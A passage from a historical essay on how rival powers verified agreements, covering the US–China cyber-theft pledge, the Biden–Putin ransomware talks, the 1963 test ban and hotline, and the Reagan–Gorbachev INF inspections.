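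American pressure fits the dates better. FireEye's monthly count was above 70 in April 2014, the indictment came in May, and the decline began that summer. The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline but could account for the further drop before Xi's visit. But Xi had also been cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own ends, which could include hacking companies for money, and in February 2014 he took charge of a new party body on internet security.

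The army's reorganisation fits the timing of the decline less well. Xi created the Strategic Support Force, which brought the army's hackers under one command, on the last day of 2015, when the decline was already well advanced, though preparations may have disrupted their work earlier. If Xi wanted tighter control of these units anyway, the pledge required little sacrifice from him and gave him one more reason to rein them in. American pressure would then have helped a Chinese reform along without Washington planning it.

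Segal and Laskai consider a more cynical possibility in *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper. Beijing may have planned all along to move commercial spying from the army's hackers, who were fairly easy to detect, to more skilful ones at the Ministry of State Security, and used the pledge to get diplomatic credit for the pause. Later events fit this account. APT10 broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, so one intrusion could give it access to many clients' networks.

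Stealth does not explain everything, though. From late 2015 the Russian security firm Kaspersky saw a burst of spying in Russia, India, Japan and South Korea by Chinese-speaking groups. Reuters (2016) reported that one of them seemed to have switched from attacking American energy companies to attacking Russian government offices. Kaspersky could still recognise these groups, so their change of targets looks more like a decision to leave American companies alone for a while than better stealth.

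American pressure and Xi's own reforms probably began the decline in commercial theft, and the pledge probably helped keep it down for about two years. Segal and Laskai's other explanation for the theft's return is that the trade war removed Beijing's reason to hold back. In 2015 China could avoid sanctions by showing restraint. By 2018 Washington was imposing tariffs and restricting Chinese investment over a long list of complaints, and Chinese officials may have thought keeping this one promise would no longer benefit them.

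### Security firms as unofficial monitors

*China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, a note by the American law firm Akin Gump, pointed out that Washington might not want to publish its proof against China for fear of exposing its intelligence sources. A private firm can publish evidence from its customers' networks without that worry, and other firms can compare it with what they have seen.

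Private firms' reports in China's favor also had some credibility. In June 2016 security executives said Beijing appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). FireEye had built much of its reputation on exposing Chinese hackers and sold protection against them, so it had little to gain by saying they had become less of a threat. Calvert's theory says people should believe this kind of statement against interest. Beijing had called Mandiant's 2013 findings irresponsible, and would have had less reason to trust the same people when they accused it again.

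These firms' evidence was not fully independent of the government's either. The 2018 counterintelligence report took several of its examples of Chinese activity from FireEye, PricewaterhouseCoopers and other private companies, so when an official and a security firm agreed, they were sometimes relying on the same investigation.

Publishing evidence of hacking also helped the hackers. After a report in late 2014 exposed a tool that one Chinese group had used for years, the group built replacements that were harder to detect. A security firm that publishes its evidence, partly to attract customers, shows a cheating government how it got caught, whereas an inspector under an arms treaty can report privately to the governments concerned.

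The firms could do this work only because break-ins happen on the victim's own computers, which the victim can let them inspect. A state has no such access to a rival's military command software.

### Biden, Putin and ransomware, 2021–2022

Six years later Joe Biden tried to get a similar result from Vladimir Putin. Ransomware gangs, many of them in Russia, were locking American organisations out of their data and demanding payment. In May 2021 one such attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Biden met Putin in Geneva in June and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack. They agreed that experts from the White House and the Kremlin would discuss such limits and follow up on particular cases.

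Biden asked Putin to act against criminals on Russian soil, which was easier to observe than Xi's restraint because arrests are public. In the expert talks, the Americans passed on information about individual suspects. On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service announced that it had raided the REvil gang at Washington's request and detained 14 people. An American official said that one of them was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack.

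The arrests were a real result, but Moscow probably gave up little by making them, because an operation by several countries had already forced REvil offline the previous October. Russia was also massing troops on Ukraine's border, and it may have wanted to show Washington the benefits of cooperation, which a quarrel would put at risk.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, less than six weeks after the raids. In April a Russian security official said Washington had withdrawn from the talks and closed the channel. Russian prosecutors said the Americans had given them too little evidence, and they pursued the REvil suspects mainly for offences involving stolen payment cards. In 2024 a court in St Petersburg sent four of them to prison.

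## Kennedy and Khrushchev, 1960–1963: private messages and the test ban

In 1960 a spy plane damaged the nuclear test ban talks as much as the invasion of Ukraine later damaged the ransomware talks, though the test ban talks had been more promising. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while their diplomats in Geneva tried to agree on a permanent ban. Two big questions remained by the spring of 1960, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. The three countries still had to agree on how many inspections a year each would allow on its soil, and on how long they would go without small underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. President Dwight Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were due to discuss both questions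 at a summit in Paris that May.

### The Paris summit

On 1 May 1960, a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside the Soviet Union. The US government claimed that a weather plane had strayed off course, but Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody. Eisenhower acknowledged that the plane had been spying but offered no apology. Khrushchev broke off the Paris summit and withdrew his invitation to Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union, according to CQ Almanac's *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* (1960).

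According to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart argues in *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020) that Khrushchev was close to pursuing better relations with the United States. In her account, he would have continued even after the U-2 incident if Eisenhower had not publicly flaunted what American spy planes could do. Khrushchev said that he felt "impotent".

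The order of events supports her. U-2s had been crossing Soviet territory since 1956, and Khrushchev had said little about them in public because his forces could not reach them. According to a history excerpted on a Dickinson College course page, even after 1 May he blamed hard-liners around Eisenhower, which gave the president a chance to disown the flight. Eisenhower ended that chance by publicly acknowledging it. But Khrushchev had made the affair public himself, and by pleading ignorance Eisenhower would have admitted that he did not control his own spies. In a later recollection, quoted in *The U-2 crisis, 1960*, Khrushchev complained of an "outrageous violation of our sovereignty", which suggests that the flight itself mattered too. The publicity probably made it much harder for him to keep overlooking the flights.

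Khrushchev held on to his grievance over the U-2. In July 1962, after a long conversation with him partly about inspection, the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, reported that Khrushchev had mentioned it many times, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*.

The Geneva talks continued for a while, and the halt in testing lasted until 1 September 1961, when Khrushchev ended it openly, with a day's notice, during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy, who had succeeded Eisenhower that January, resumed underground tests two weeks later. Before then, American officials had worried that Moscow was testing in secret, and the director of the CIA had told Kennedy that detecting a small test would be a "matter of luck".

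### A trade neither leader could mention

In October 1962 an American U-2 photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and he and Khrushchev exchanged urgent letters. On 26 October Khrushchev privately suggested that he would withdraw the missiles if Washington promised not to invade Cuba. In a second, public letter, he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* record that Kennedy's advisers could not tell which offer was real.

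That night the president's brother Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. Dobrynin (1962) reported the conversation to Moscow in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*. Robert Kennedy said that an American reconnaissance plane had just been shot down over Cuba, and that returning fire could start a chain reaction. He asked the Soviets to stop work on the missile bases and repeated the offer not to invade. Dobrynin asked about the American missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy answered that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in removing them but could say nothing about it in public, because NATO had formally decided to place them there and an American announcement of their removal would split the alliance. He said that removing them would take four or five months, and that only two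 or three people in Washington knew of the offer besides him and his brother.

Khrushchev publicly ordered his missiles out of Cuba the next day. He also wrote privately to Kennedy to confirm the Turkish half of the bargain. Dobrynin reported on 30 October that Robert Kennedy had handed the letter back and insisted that the understanding stay oral. The understanding therefore does not appear in the ten letters between the leaders discussed in Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010).

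The link between the two withdrawals was secret, but each side could check that the other had withdrawn its missiles. American aircraft could photograph the missiles leaving Cuba, and Soviet intelligence could find out whether the Jupiters were still in Turkey. The Jupiters were gone by the end of April 1963, about a month later than Robert Kennedy had estimated. The American promise not to invade Cuba was less formal. According to a later White House memo, published by the US State Department, the understanding on Cuba was "implicit" and "never formally buttoned down", but both sides had kept it.

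Secrecy allowed Kennedy to make a concession that the public and NATO allies would have seen as giving in to blackmail, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. To keep the secret, American officials denied for years that there had been a trade, and Time told its readers that there was no deal. The surviving American participants did not fully acknowledge the agreement until 1989, after Dobrynin had disclosed it, the Archive says. For a generation, Americans could believe that firmness alone had made Khrushchev retreat, and a later president who offered a compromise in a crisis would have looked weak by comparison. Secrecy also hurt Khrushchev, because he could not show anyone outside the leadership what he had obtained in Turkey.

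### How many inspections?

That December Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review* and a leading campaigner against nuclear tests, went to Moscow on behalf of Pope John XXIII, who wanted better relations with the Kremlin. Before he left, Cousins asked Kennedy whether he had a message for Khrushchev. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Kennedy asked him to say that Washington wanted peaceful relations and that a test ban was a good way towards them. During the visit, Cousins complained that Soviet propaganda had distorted the Vatican's statements during the missile crisis, and he later described negotiating for the release of two cardinals. Khrushchev told him that he wanted to conclude a test ban "right away", and on 19 December he wrote to Kennedy accepting inspections in principle.

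Khrushchev thought the number of annual inspections was nearly settled. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, that Washington might accept two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten, which was already a reduction from between twelve and twenty.

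Dean's own account appears in the US State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. When Kuznetsov asked about two or three inspections by invitation, Dean answered "emphatically no", but added that if Moscow accepted proper monitoring stations and obligatory inspections, "they would find us reasonable". A negotiator hoping for a deal could easily have taken this as a hint. The American interpreter supported Dean, but Burr and Montford know of no American record of the conversation.

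Other informal contacts had encouraged Khrushchev's belief. Zhukov, a *Pravda* commentator whom Khrushchev had asked Cousins to see, claimed that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him two or three inspections would be enough. Zhukov said Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy refused that number. Secretary of State Dean Rusk recorded Zhukov's account in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. Khrushchev also thought Washington had endorsed a plan for sealed automatic earthquake monitors, which scientists had discussed at an unofficial Pugwash conference. Kennedy had to explain that the Americans who signed the scientists' statement spoke only for themselves, and that none was a seismologist.

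Burr and Montford and Time's *Test Ban Chronology* give the yearly number of inspections that each side proposed on Soviet soil:

| | Washington asked for | Moscow offered |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None, from November |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Inspections in principle | None |

Kennedy had privately authorised his representative to settle for five inspections a year, so the real gap in early 1963 may have been only two. Khrushchev could not easily close it. According to Wittner, he had persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three because he thought that would satisfy Washington. In March he told the British ambassador that he would not add any more. Burr and Montford doubt that agreement on a number would have been enough, because the two sides also disagreed about how the inspections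 would work.

The number of inspections did matter, though. The American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. Suppose any secret tests are among those 100, and inspectors choose at random and always recognise a test site. With 20 inspections, a country that carries out two secret tests has a 36 per cent chance of being caught. In the earlier example, a one-third chance was enough to make cheating no longer worthwhile. With seven inspections, the country would have to carry out six tests to face about the same risk, and with three inspections, 13. Inspectors could improve the odds by using intelligence to decide where to look. But Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American negotiators, thought in 1959 that even an inspection would have little chance of success.

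Washington's demands had also rested partly on a mistake. After a series of tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts concluded that small earthquakes that could be confused with nuclear explosions were much more common in the Soviet Union than scientists had assumed. Soviet negotiators rightly challenged the figures. The analysts' work was so secret that Americans took several years to find the error.

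Khrushchev believed that the inspectors would be spies. He had some grounds for this, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into Soviet society. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". If he refused in order to hide that weakness, his refusal was poor evidence that he meant to cheat.

### Cousins returns to Moscow

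Kennedy met Cousins for 80 minutes in March 1963 and asked him to see Khrushchev again. In April Khrushchev, angry about the inspections, received Cousins at his country retreat. After six hours Khrushchev agreed to treat the dispute as "an honest misunderstanding", but said "the next move" was Kennedy's. Under Kydd's theory of mediators, a lifelong peace campaigner like Cousins should have had trouble vouching for Washington, because he would have wanted a treaty in any case. It probably helped that Khrushchev knew Kennedy had sent Cousins and could compare what Cousins said with the president's letters.

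On 15 April Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote jointly to Khrushchev, offering to send very senior representatives who could speak for them in Moscow (US State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Because the leaders were also communicating directly, it is hard to say how much difference Cousins made. Pietrobon (2016) considers his role important and overlooked, but also describes his part as small. Cousins's influence is clearer in the speech Kennedy gave at American University in Washington on 10 June. He had urged Kennedy to make it, and the president's speechwriter drew on his draft. Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in Kennedy's White House, wrote that the State Department would never have proposed such a speech. Kennedy used it to call for a fresh start on a test ban and announce talks in Moscow. Khrushchev called it the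 best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

### Banning what each side could detect

On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Washington had suggested such a limited ban several times since 1959, but he had rejected it until that spring. The limited ban removed the argument over inspectors, because each side could watch for these tests with its own instruments. An explosion in the open air sends sound waves over very long distances and leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. American acoustic sensors had picked up the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost immediately. Underground tests were harder to identify because the tremor can look like a small earthquake, and scientists had calculated that a large enough cavity would muffle it.

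The negotiators agreed on a text within ten days of meeting Khrushchev on 15 July, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The treaty left underground testing legal. Cheating would have been hardest to detect there, so the treaty avoided a ban that instruments could not verify. A year earlier, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had noted that under such a ban the United States could test underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

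The treaty also let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. Washington wanted this mainly in case China began testing.

The three governments kept their promise to stop testing in the atmosphere, but the treaty did much less to slow the development of weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, supported it only on conditions that included an "aggressive" programme of underground tests and readiness to resume testing in the air. With their support, Kennedy won the Senate vote by 80 to 19, and underground testing became routine. France and China never signed. France went on to carry out 50 tests in the atmosphere, and China 23. Moscow did not accept intrusive inspection until the 1980s, under Gorbachev. A treaty banning all tests came only in 1996, when detection was much better, and neither the United States nor China has ratified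 it.

### Osgood's scheme and the summer of 1963

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had suggested another way for rivals to start cooperating without trust or inspectors. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One government declares that it wants to reduce tension, then announces a small step and a date for it. It carries out the step on time even if the rival has promised nothing, and invites the rival to answer with a step of its own choice. Each step must be easy for the rival to see and must leave the government able to defend itself and retaliate. If the rival responds, the next steps can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government resists firmly on that point but remains willing to continue.

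*The Kennedy Experiment*, by the sociologist Etzioni (1970), treats the months after Kennedy's speech as a real trial of this idea. Kennedy announced in the speech that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. Five days later Khrushchev said he would stop producing strategic bombers. The test ban followed in August. In October Kennedy approved grain sales to the Soviet Union, and both countries backed a UN resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Etzioni thought each public gesture made the next one easier.

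The diplomatic record offers his critics considerable support. Kennedy and Macmillan had offered to send envoys eight weeks before the speech, and the three leaders had already agreed on the Moscow talks that Kennedy announced in it. Khrushchev also had a strong reason to sign. His quarrel with China was at its height that July, and W. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate Beijing. The gestures were also small concessions. Washington and Moscow had tested more than 200 weapons between them in 1961 and 1962, so pausing tests was less of a sacrifice than it seemed, and missiles were making bombers less important. The speech may still have had an effect, since Khrushchev changed his mind about a limited ban around the time he heard it. But the private letters, the Chinese quarrel and the public gestures came so close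 together that nobody can separate their effects.

The testing halt of 1958 to 1961 is a less encouraging example. It also began with an announced step, when Moscow stopped its tests in March 1958 and invited others to follow. It lasted almost three years before Khrushchev abandoned it over Berlin. Reciprocal steps can evidently last for a time without inspectors, but they can end when another dispute becomes more important.

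### The hotline

The hotline does not fit Etzioni's sequence well either, because the two governments began arranging it before Kennedy's speech. Washington proposed a direct link in December 1962, while leaders still remembered how slowly their messages had travelled during the missile crisis. Moscow accepted on 5 April 1963, according to Miller (2020). American and Soviet diplomats signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) in Geneva on 20 June, ten days after the speech.

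The hotline was a pair of teleprinter terminals, not a red telephone, connected by cables under the Atlantic and across Europe, with a radio circuit as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated, which gave leaders time to think. The historian Bernd Greiner told DW's *Ukraine war* that both governments also considered it safer from eavesdroppers than a telephone. It went into service on 30 August 1963, and operators tested it every hour, which kept the machines working and the operators in practice. For these tests, the Pentagon often sent baseball scores and the Kremlin sent passages from Russian literature, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. In the first real message, Washington told Moscow that Kennedy had been assassinated.

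The hotline's first serious use came in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message to President Lyndon Johnson. Washington later used the line to explain the movements of American warships in the Mediterranean, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Moscow might otherwise have mistaken these movements for an intervention, which was much the kind of misunderstanding the hotline was designed to prevent.

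Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, found that Moscow used the hotline much more broadly than the two governments had planned in 1963, because it did not regard the line as special. They consider it a poor channel for crisis negotiations. A message could reach the other capital within minutes, but the ordinary diplomats who had to do the rest of the work could not always keep up.

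## Reagan, Gorbachev and support for Soviet reform, 1985–1991

Khrushchev refused to admit more than a few American inspectors because he thought they would be spies. In December 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that let Americans live beside a Soviet missile plant and check what left it. He and Ronald Reagan had been quite suspicious of each other when they began their contact with a few letters.

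In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Two weeks later he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for space-based defences against nuclear missiles. That November the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, warned the Kremlin that a NATO exercise might be cover for an attack. According to Hunt and Reynolds in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, the Soviet alarm shocked Reagan into a more conciliatory line. Reagan wrote private letters to Soviet leaders, but three of them died in under two and a half years. Gorbachev took over in March 1985. He wanted above all to reform the economy, and the armed forces were consuming 20 or 30 per cent of its output.

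### Geneva and Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev reached no arms agreement when they met in Geneva in November 1985. In the formal sessions they quarrelled over SDI, the planned American missile shield, because Gorbachev feared that the United States could strike first and then use it against the few Soviet missiles that survived. But they also talked by a fire in a lakeside pool house, with only interpreters present, and got on well. They agreed to visit each other's capitals and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a statement that Trump, Xi and Putin repeated in Shenzhen 41 years later.

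Gorbachev remembered a "spark of electric mutual trust", but little came of it over the next ten months. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The director of the US arms control agency called the idea "largely propaganda", according to records published by the National Security Archive. Reagan resented getting only a day's notice and showed it by no longer writing to Gorbachev by hand. But he overruled the advisers who wanted to dismiss the proposal, and told them to reply that Washington shared the plan's overall goals.

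That September Gorbachev asked for a quick meeting in Iceland or London. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) uses both governments' records to show that American officials badly misjudged what he wanted. A White House expert expected him to be coy, but he brought an all-or-nothing package. Both countries would halve their long-range nuclear forces and remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, both would keep to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, for at least ten more years, and Washington would confine SDI research to laboratories.

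By the second afternoon in Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev were discussing eliminating all ballistic missiles, or perhaps all nuclear weapons. The talks broke down over Gorbachev's demand that SDI testing be confined to laboratories. Reagan believed that Congress would not fund SDI under that limit, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, and he told Gorbachev that the American right was already attacking him. Gorbachev said that people at home would call him a fool if he gave up missiles while the Americans prepared weapons for space. He doubted Reagan's offer to share SDI, saying that the Americans would not even share milking machines.

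Reagan's offer to share missile defences would have been hard to believe whoever made it, because a later president would have had to keep the promise. Under the American proposal, neither side could deploy defences for ten years, long after Reagan would have left office. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the American negotiators that their terms required "an exceptional level of trust".

The two governments were closer on SDI testing than they realised. On 30 October the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, decided it could accept SDI tests anywhere except in space, but it would not say so until Washington had defined "laboratory". A Soviet official had hinted to George Shultz, the US secretary of state, that Moscow might give way. Shultz wanted to explore this, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed any limits on SDI and won the argument. The Soviet foreign minister,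 Eduard Shevardnadze, therefore never revealed the concession.

In Washington, officials could not agree on what Reagan had offered. Savranskaya and Blanton report that the American and Soviet transcripts match closely, but Reagan afterwards described the offer sometimes as covering ballistic missiles and sometimes as covering all nuclear weapons. Unusually, American officials drew up two versions of their record of the final session, one of which survives as the State Department's *Cold War* (1986). The Joint Chiefs of Staff then objected that giving up ballistic missiles would mean spending far more on conventional forces. The two leaders, negotiating alone, had moved faster than their specialists could follow. This brought them close to a historic bargain, but it also led Reagan's government to retreat from it.

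### A prime minister, a writer and some seismologists

Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had helped to bring the two men together. Gorbachev visited her in December 1984, three months before he took power. She told the BBC afterwards that she liked him and that "we can do business together", and within days she repeated her good opinion to Reagan at Camp David. Reagan had reason to listen, because she was his closest foreign ally and loathed communism. Kydd's theory of mediators and Calvert's older argument about advice that goes against the adviser's known bias both suggest that such an endorsement should carry weight.

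But Thatcher was vouching for Gorbachev as a man she could talk to, not for any promise he might make about missiles. She also believed in nuclear deterrence, so after opening the way to the talks, she helped narrow what they could produce. A month after Reykjavik, she took a draft statement to Camp David and got Reagan to reaffirm deterrence.

Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russian history, had no official position. Reagan first met her in January 1984, before she went to Moscow to ask about reviving cultural exchanges, and he invited her back many times over the next four years. She taught him the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", which he recited to Gorbachev at Reykjavik. She also described Russians to him as religious, proud and frightened of war, a picture he could not easily get from intelligence reports on their missiles. In March 1988 Gorbachev used backchannels to urge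 Reagan to disown the "evil empire" remark in public. Hunt and Reynolds cite the record of a conversation Reagan had with Massie that month. Reagan disowned the remark in Red Square on 31 May, though nobody can show that he would have spoken differently without her.

The third contact led to the installation of instruments for monitoring nuclear tests. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited Washington to do the same. Reagan's officials refused, partly because they said nobody could verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place seismometers near each other's national test sites. The physicist Thomas Cochran arranged the project for the Americans. His Soviet partner was Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev. The project needed a supporter with that kind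 of access because it involved working beside a secret military site.

That July, within weeks of the two private and academic bodies signing their agreement, American university seismologists set up their first station in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet test site. Instruments that close pick up rapid vibrations that fade before reaching stations abroad, and these make it easier to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Kennedy and Khrushchev had argued over sealed automatic monitors for the same purpose but never installed any.

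The stations were of limited use for recording Soviet nuclear tests. Moscow held none during its own halt, and when it resumed testing in February 1987, the Soviet military made the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions. The scientists still learned how the local rock carried vibrations by recording earthquakes and, later, chemical explosions set off for the purpose. Their work also showed that Soviet officials would let foreigners with equipment into a closed region. In 1988 the two governments adopted the idea, and each measured a nuclear test at the other's site. In 1990 they agreed on detailed rules for monitoring larger underground tests, and the US Senate approved a treaty limiting the size of tests that the two countries had signed in 1974.

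### A treaty with inspectors

Gorbachev was already moving towards accepting inspection. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign officers inspect military exercises on its soil. The next month at Reykjavík, Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection of missile cuts, a long-standing American demand that earlier arms treaties had not met, according to Wikipedia's *Reykjavík Summit*.

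Gorbachev could not use that concession while he insisted on settling everything at once. By February 1987 Reagan's party had lost control of the Senate, and investigators were looking into his officials' secret sale of arms to Iran. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that the all-or-nothing package now only limited Soviet options. The Politburo agreed the next day to negotiate separately on intermediate-range missiles, which could fly about 1,000 to 5,500 kilometres.

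When Shultz went to Moscow in April, Gorbachev agreed to eliminate these missiles everywhere, not just in Europe, and offered to scrap shorter-range ones too. The Soviet Union had deployed about 160 of the shorter-range missiles and the United States none. Shultz's instructions required him to defend an American right to build some, which astonished Gorbachev. He was also willing to accept more inspection than the Americans were. The United States had long called for inspectors to be allowed almost anywhere, but once the Soviets seemed willing, American officials began to worry about Soviet inspectors in their own weapons plants.

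A complete ban was easier to check than a limit because any missile found would prove a breach. If the Soviet Union had kept 100 missiles in Asia, as the leaders had discussed at Reykjavik, an American who saw one on a Soviet road would have had to work out whether it was one of the permitted 100.

Under the treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987, each government listed its missiles and where it kept them. Inspectors could watch the other side destroy the missiles and, for the first three years, make 20 short-notice visits a year to listed sites, with fewer after that. American inspectors also lived outside the factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, for 13 years. The factory assembled a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so they measured what left the gate and could look inside containers. Soviet inspectors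 did the same at a plant in Utah.

By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors had no right to search unlisted places, so a government could have hidden a missile in a forest, but it would have had to keep it hidden from satellites and could never have tested it without risking detection. Inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. The main alleged breach therefore came after inspections had ended, though by then Russia's leaders and their reasons for wanting the treaty had also changed.

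The Washington summit was largely ceremonial, because Shultz, Shevardnadze and their staffs had already done the negotiating. The treaty signed there covered only about five per cent of the two countries' nuclear weapons. Gorbachev had hoped to sign a treaty on long-range weapons at the Moscow summit of May and June 1988, but the US Navy would not give up its sea-launched cruise missiles, and Reagan's staff had looked for ways to slow the talks down. That treaty was not signed until 1991.

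### Helping a rival's reforms

Gorbachev told the Politburo that he could not solve the problems of *perestroika*, his programme of economic and political reform, without spending much less on the military. The missile treaty with Washington saved little by itself, since missiles already built cost far less to keep than an army. It helped him more by making an attack look less likely, so he could argue for bigger cuts elsewhere. In December 1988 he announced at the United Nations that he would reduce the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, without asking for anything in return.

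American goodwill also gave Gorbachev authority at home. Before the Moscow summit he circulated a list of domestic changes, including the first elected legislature since the revolution, and afterwards he pushed them through a party conference. During the summit, Reagan walked round Red Square and took back his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire", which made it hard for conservatives to claim that the West was bent on destroying the country. Hunt and Reynolds conclude that the summit mattered more for Gorbachev's reforms than for relations between the two countries.

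Reciprocal support for reforms works best when one leader asks for something that the other can use. Reagan pressed for the release of dissidents and freer emigration for Soviet Jews. In December 1986 Gorbachev let the physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile, knowing that he would criticise the government. This answered an American complaint and served Gorbachev's own aim of more open debate. Reagan gained too, because the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty gave him a success after the Iran-Contra scandal.

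George H. W. Bush, who became president in January 1989, began by ordering a long review of policy towards the Soviet Union. In May he said publicly that he wanted *perestroika* to succeed. When he met Gorbachev at Malta that December, weeks after the Berlin Wall opened, he promised to work towards normal trade and avoided any show of triumph. They signed a trade agreement in June 1990, but Bush would not send it to Congress until Moscow had passed a law on emigration, and many in Congress were angry about Soviet pressure on Lithuania. West Germany gave far more money than the United States. In September 1990, during the negotiations on German unity, it promised 12 billion marks, mostly to bring Soviet troops home and house them, and an interest-free loan of 3 billion.

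By the summer of 1991 the Soviet economy was shrinking fast. The Soviet economist Grigory Yavlinsky had worked with Graham Allison and others at Harvard on a "grand bargain", in which Western governments would give $15 billion to $20 billion a year for three years if Moscow carried out market reforms in stages. Gorbachev did not adopt the plan in full. When he met the leaders of the G7, the seven largest Western economies, in London on 17 July, he asked for help in joining the world economy, including full membership of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). According to the Soviet account of his lunch with Bush that day, he asked why the West could find $100 billion for a regional war (the Gulf War) but not for remaking the Soviet Union.

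The leaders offered technical advice and a "special association" with the IMF and the World Bank, but no large sums. Bush's officials thought that the reform plan was vague and that the money would disappear. They also pointed out that Moscow was still spending heavily on weapons and subsidising Cuba. These were sensible objections to a loan, but a poor answer to Gorbachev, who had given up the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe and needed something to show for it.

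Gorbachev's concessions had been losing him support at home for years. In 1986 he told the Politburo that his generals were "hissing among themselves" about disarming the country. They especially resented his agreement to scrap the Oka, a new missile whose range, by Soviet figures, was too short for the treaty to cover. In May 1987 a West German teenager landed a light plane in Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to retire about 150 senior officers. He made Dmitry Yazov defence minister, but Yazov joined the coup against him in August 1991, a month after the London meeting.

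The coup plotters' most urgent aim was to stop a treaty that would have transferred power to the Soviet republics, so financial aid from the G7 might not have saved Gorbachev. The coup failed, but he never recovered his authority. He was already losing control of the state when he and Bush announced the withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons that autumn, and he resigned in December. Russia and three other former republics took over the Soviet Union's obligations under the missile treaty, and inspections continued.

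### The lesson drawn in Beijing

McGuire writes that leading strategists in China's army call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Xi blames the decline on a loss of conviction. In a private speech in December 2012, quoted in Chang's *Trump and Xi* (2026), he said that when the Soviet party fell, "nobody was a real man" and nobody came out to resist.

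Both reports come second-hand through Americans who want a tougher policy on China. The American scholar David Shambaugh found a wider range of views in his 2008 study of the Chinese Communist Party's internal debates. Chinese analysts also blamed the Soviet collapse on a stagnant economy, a ruling party that had stopped adapting and the cost of the arms race. The last of these is a reason to limit competition. The argument that arms cuts left the Soviet Union defenceless is also weak, because the country still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it collapsed.

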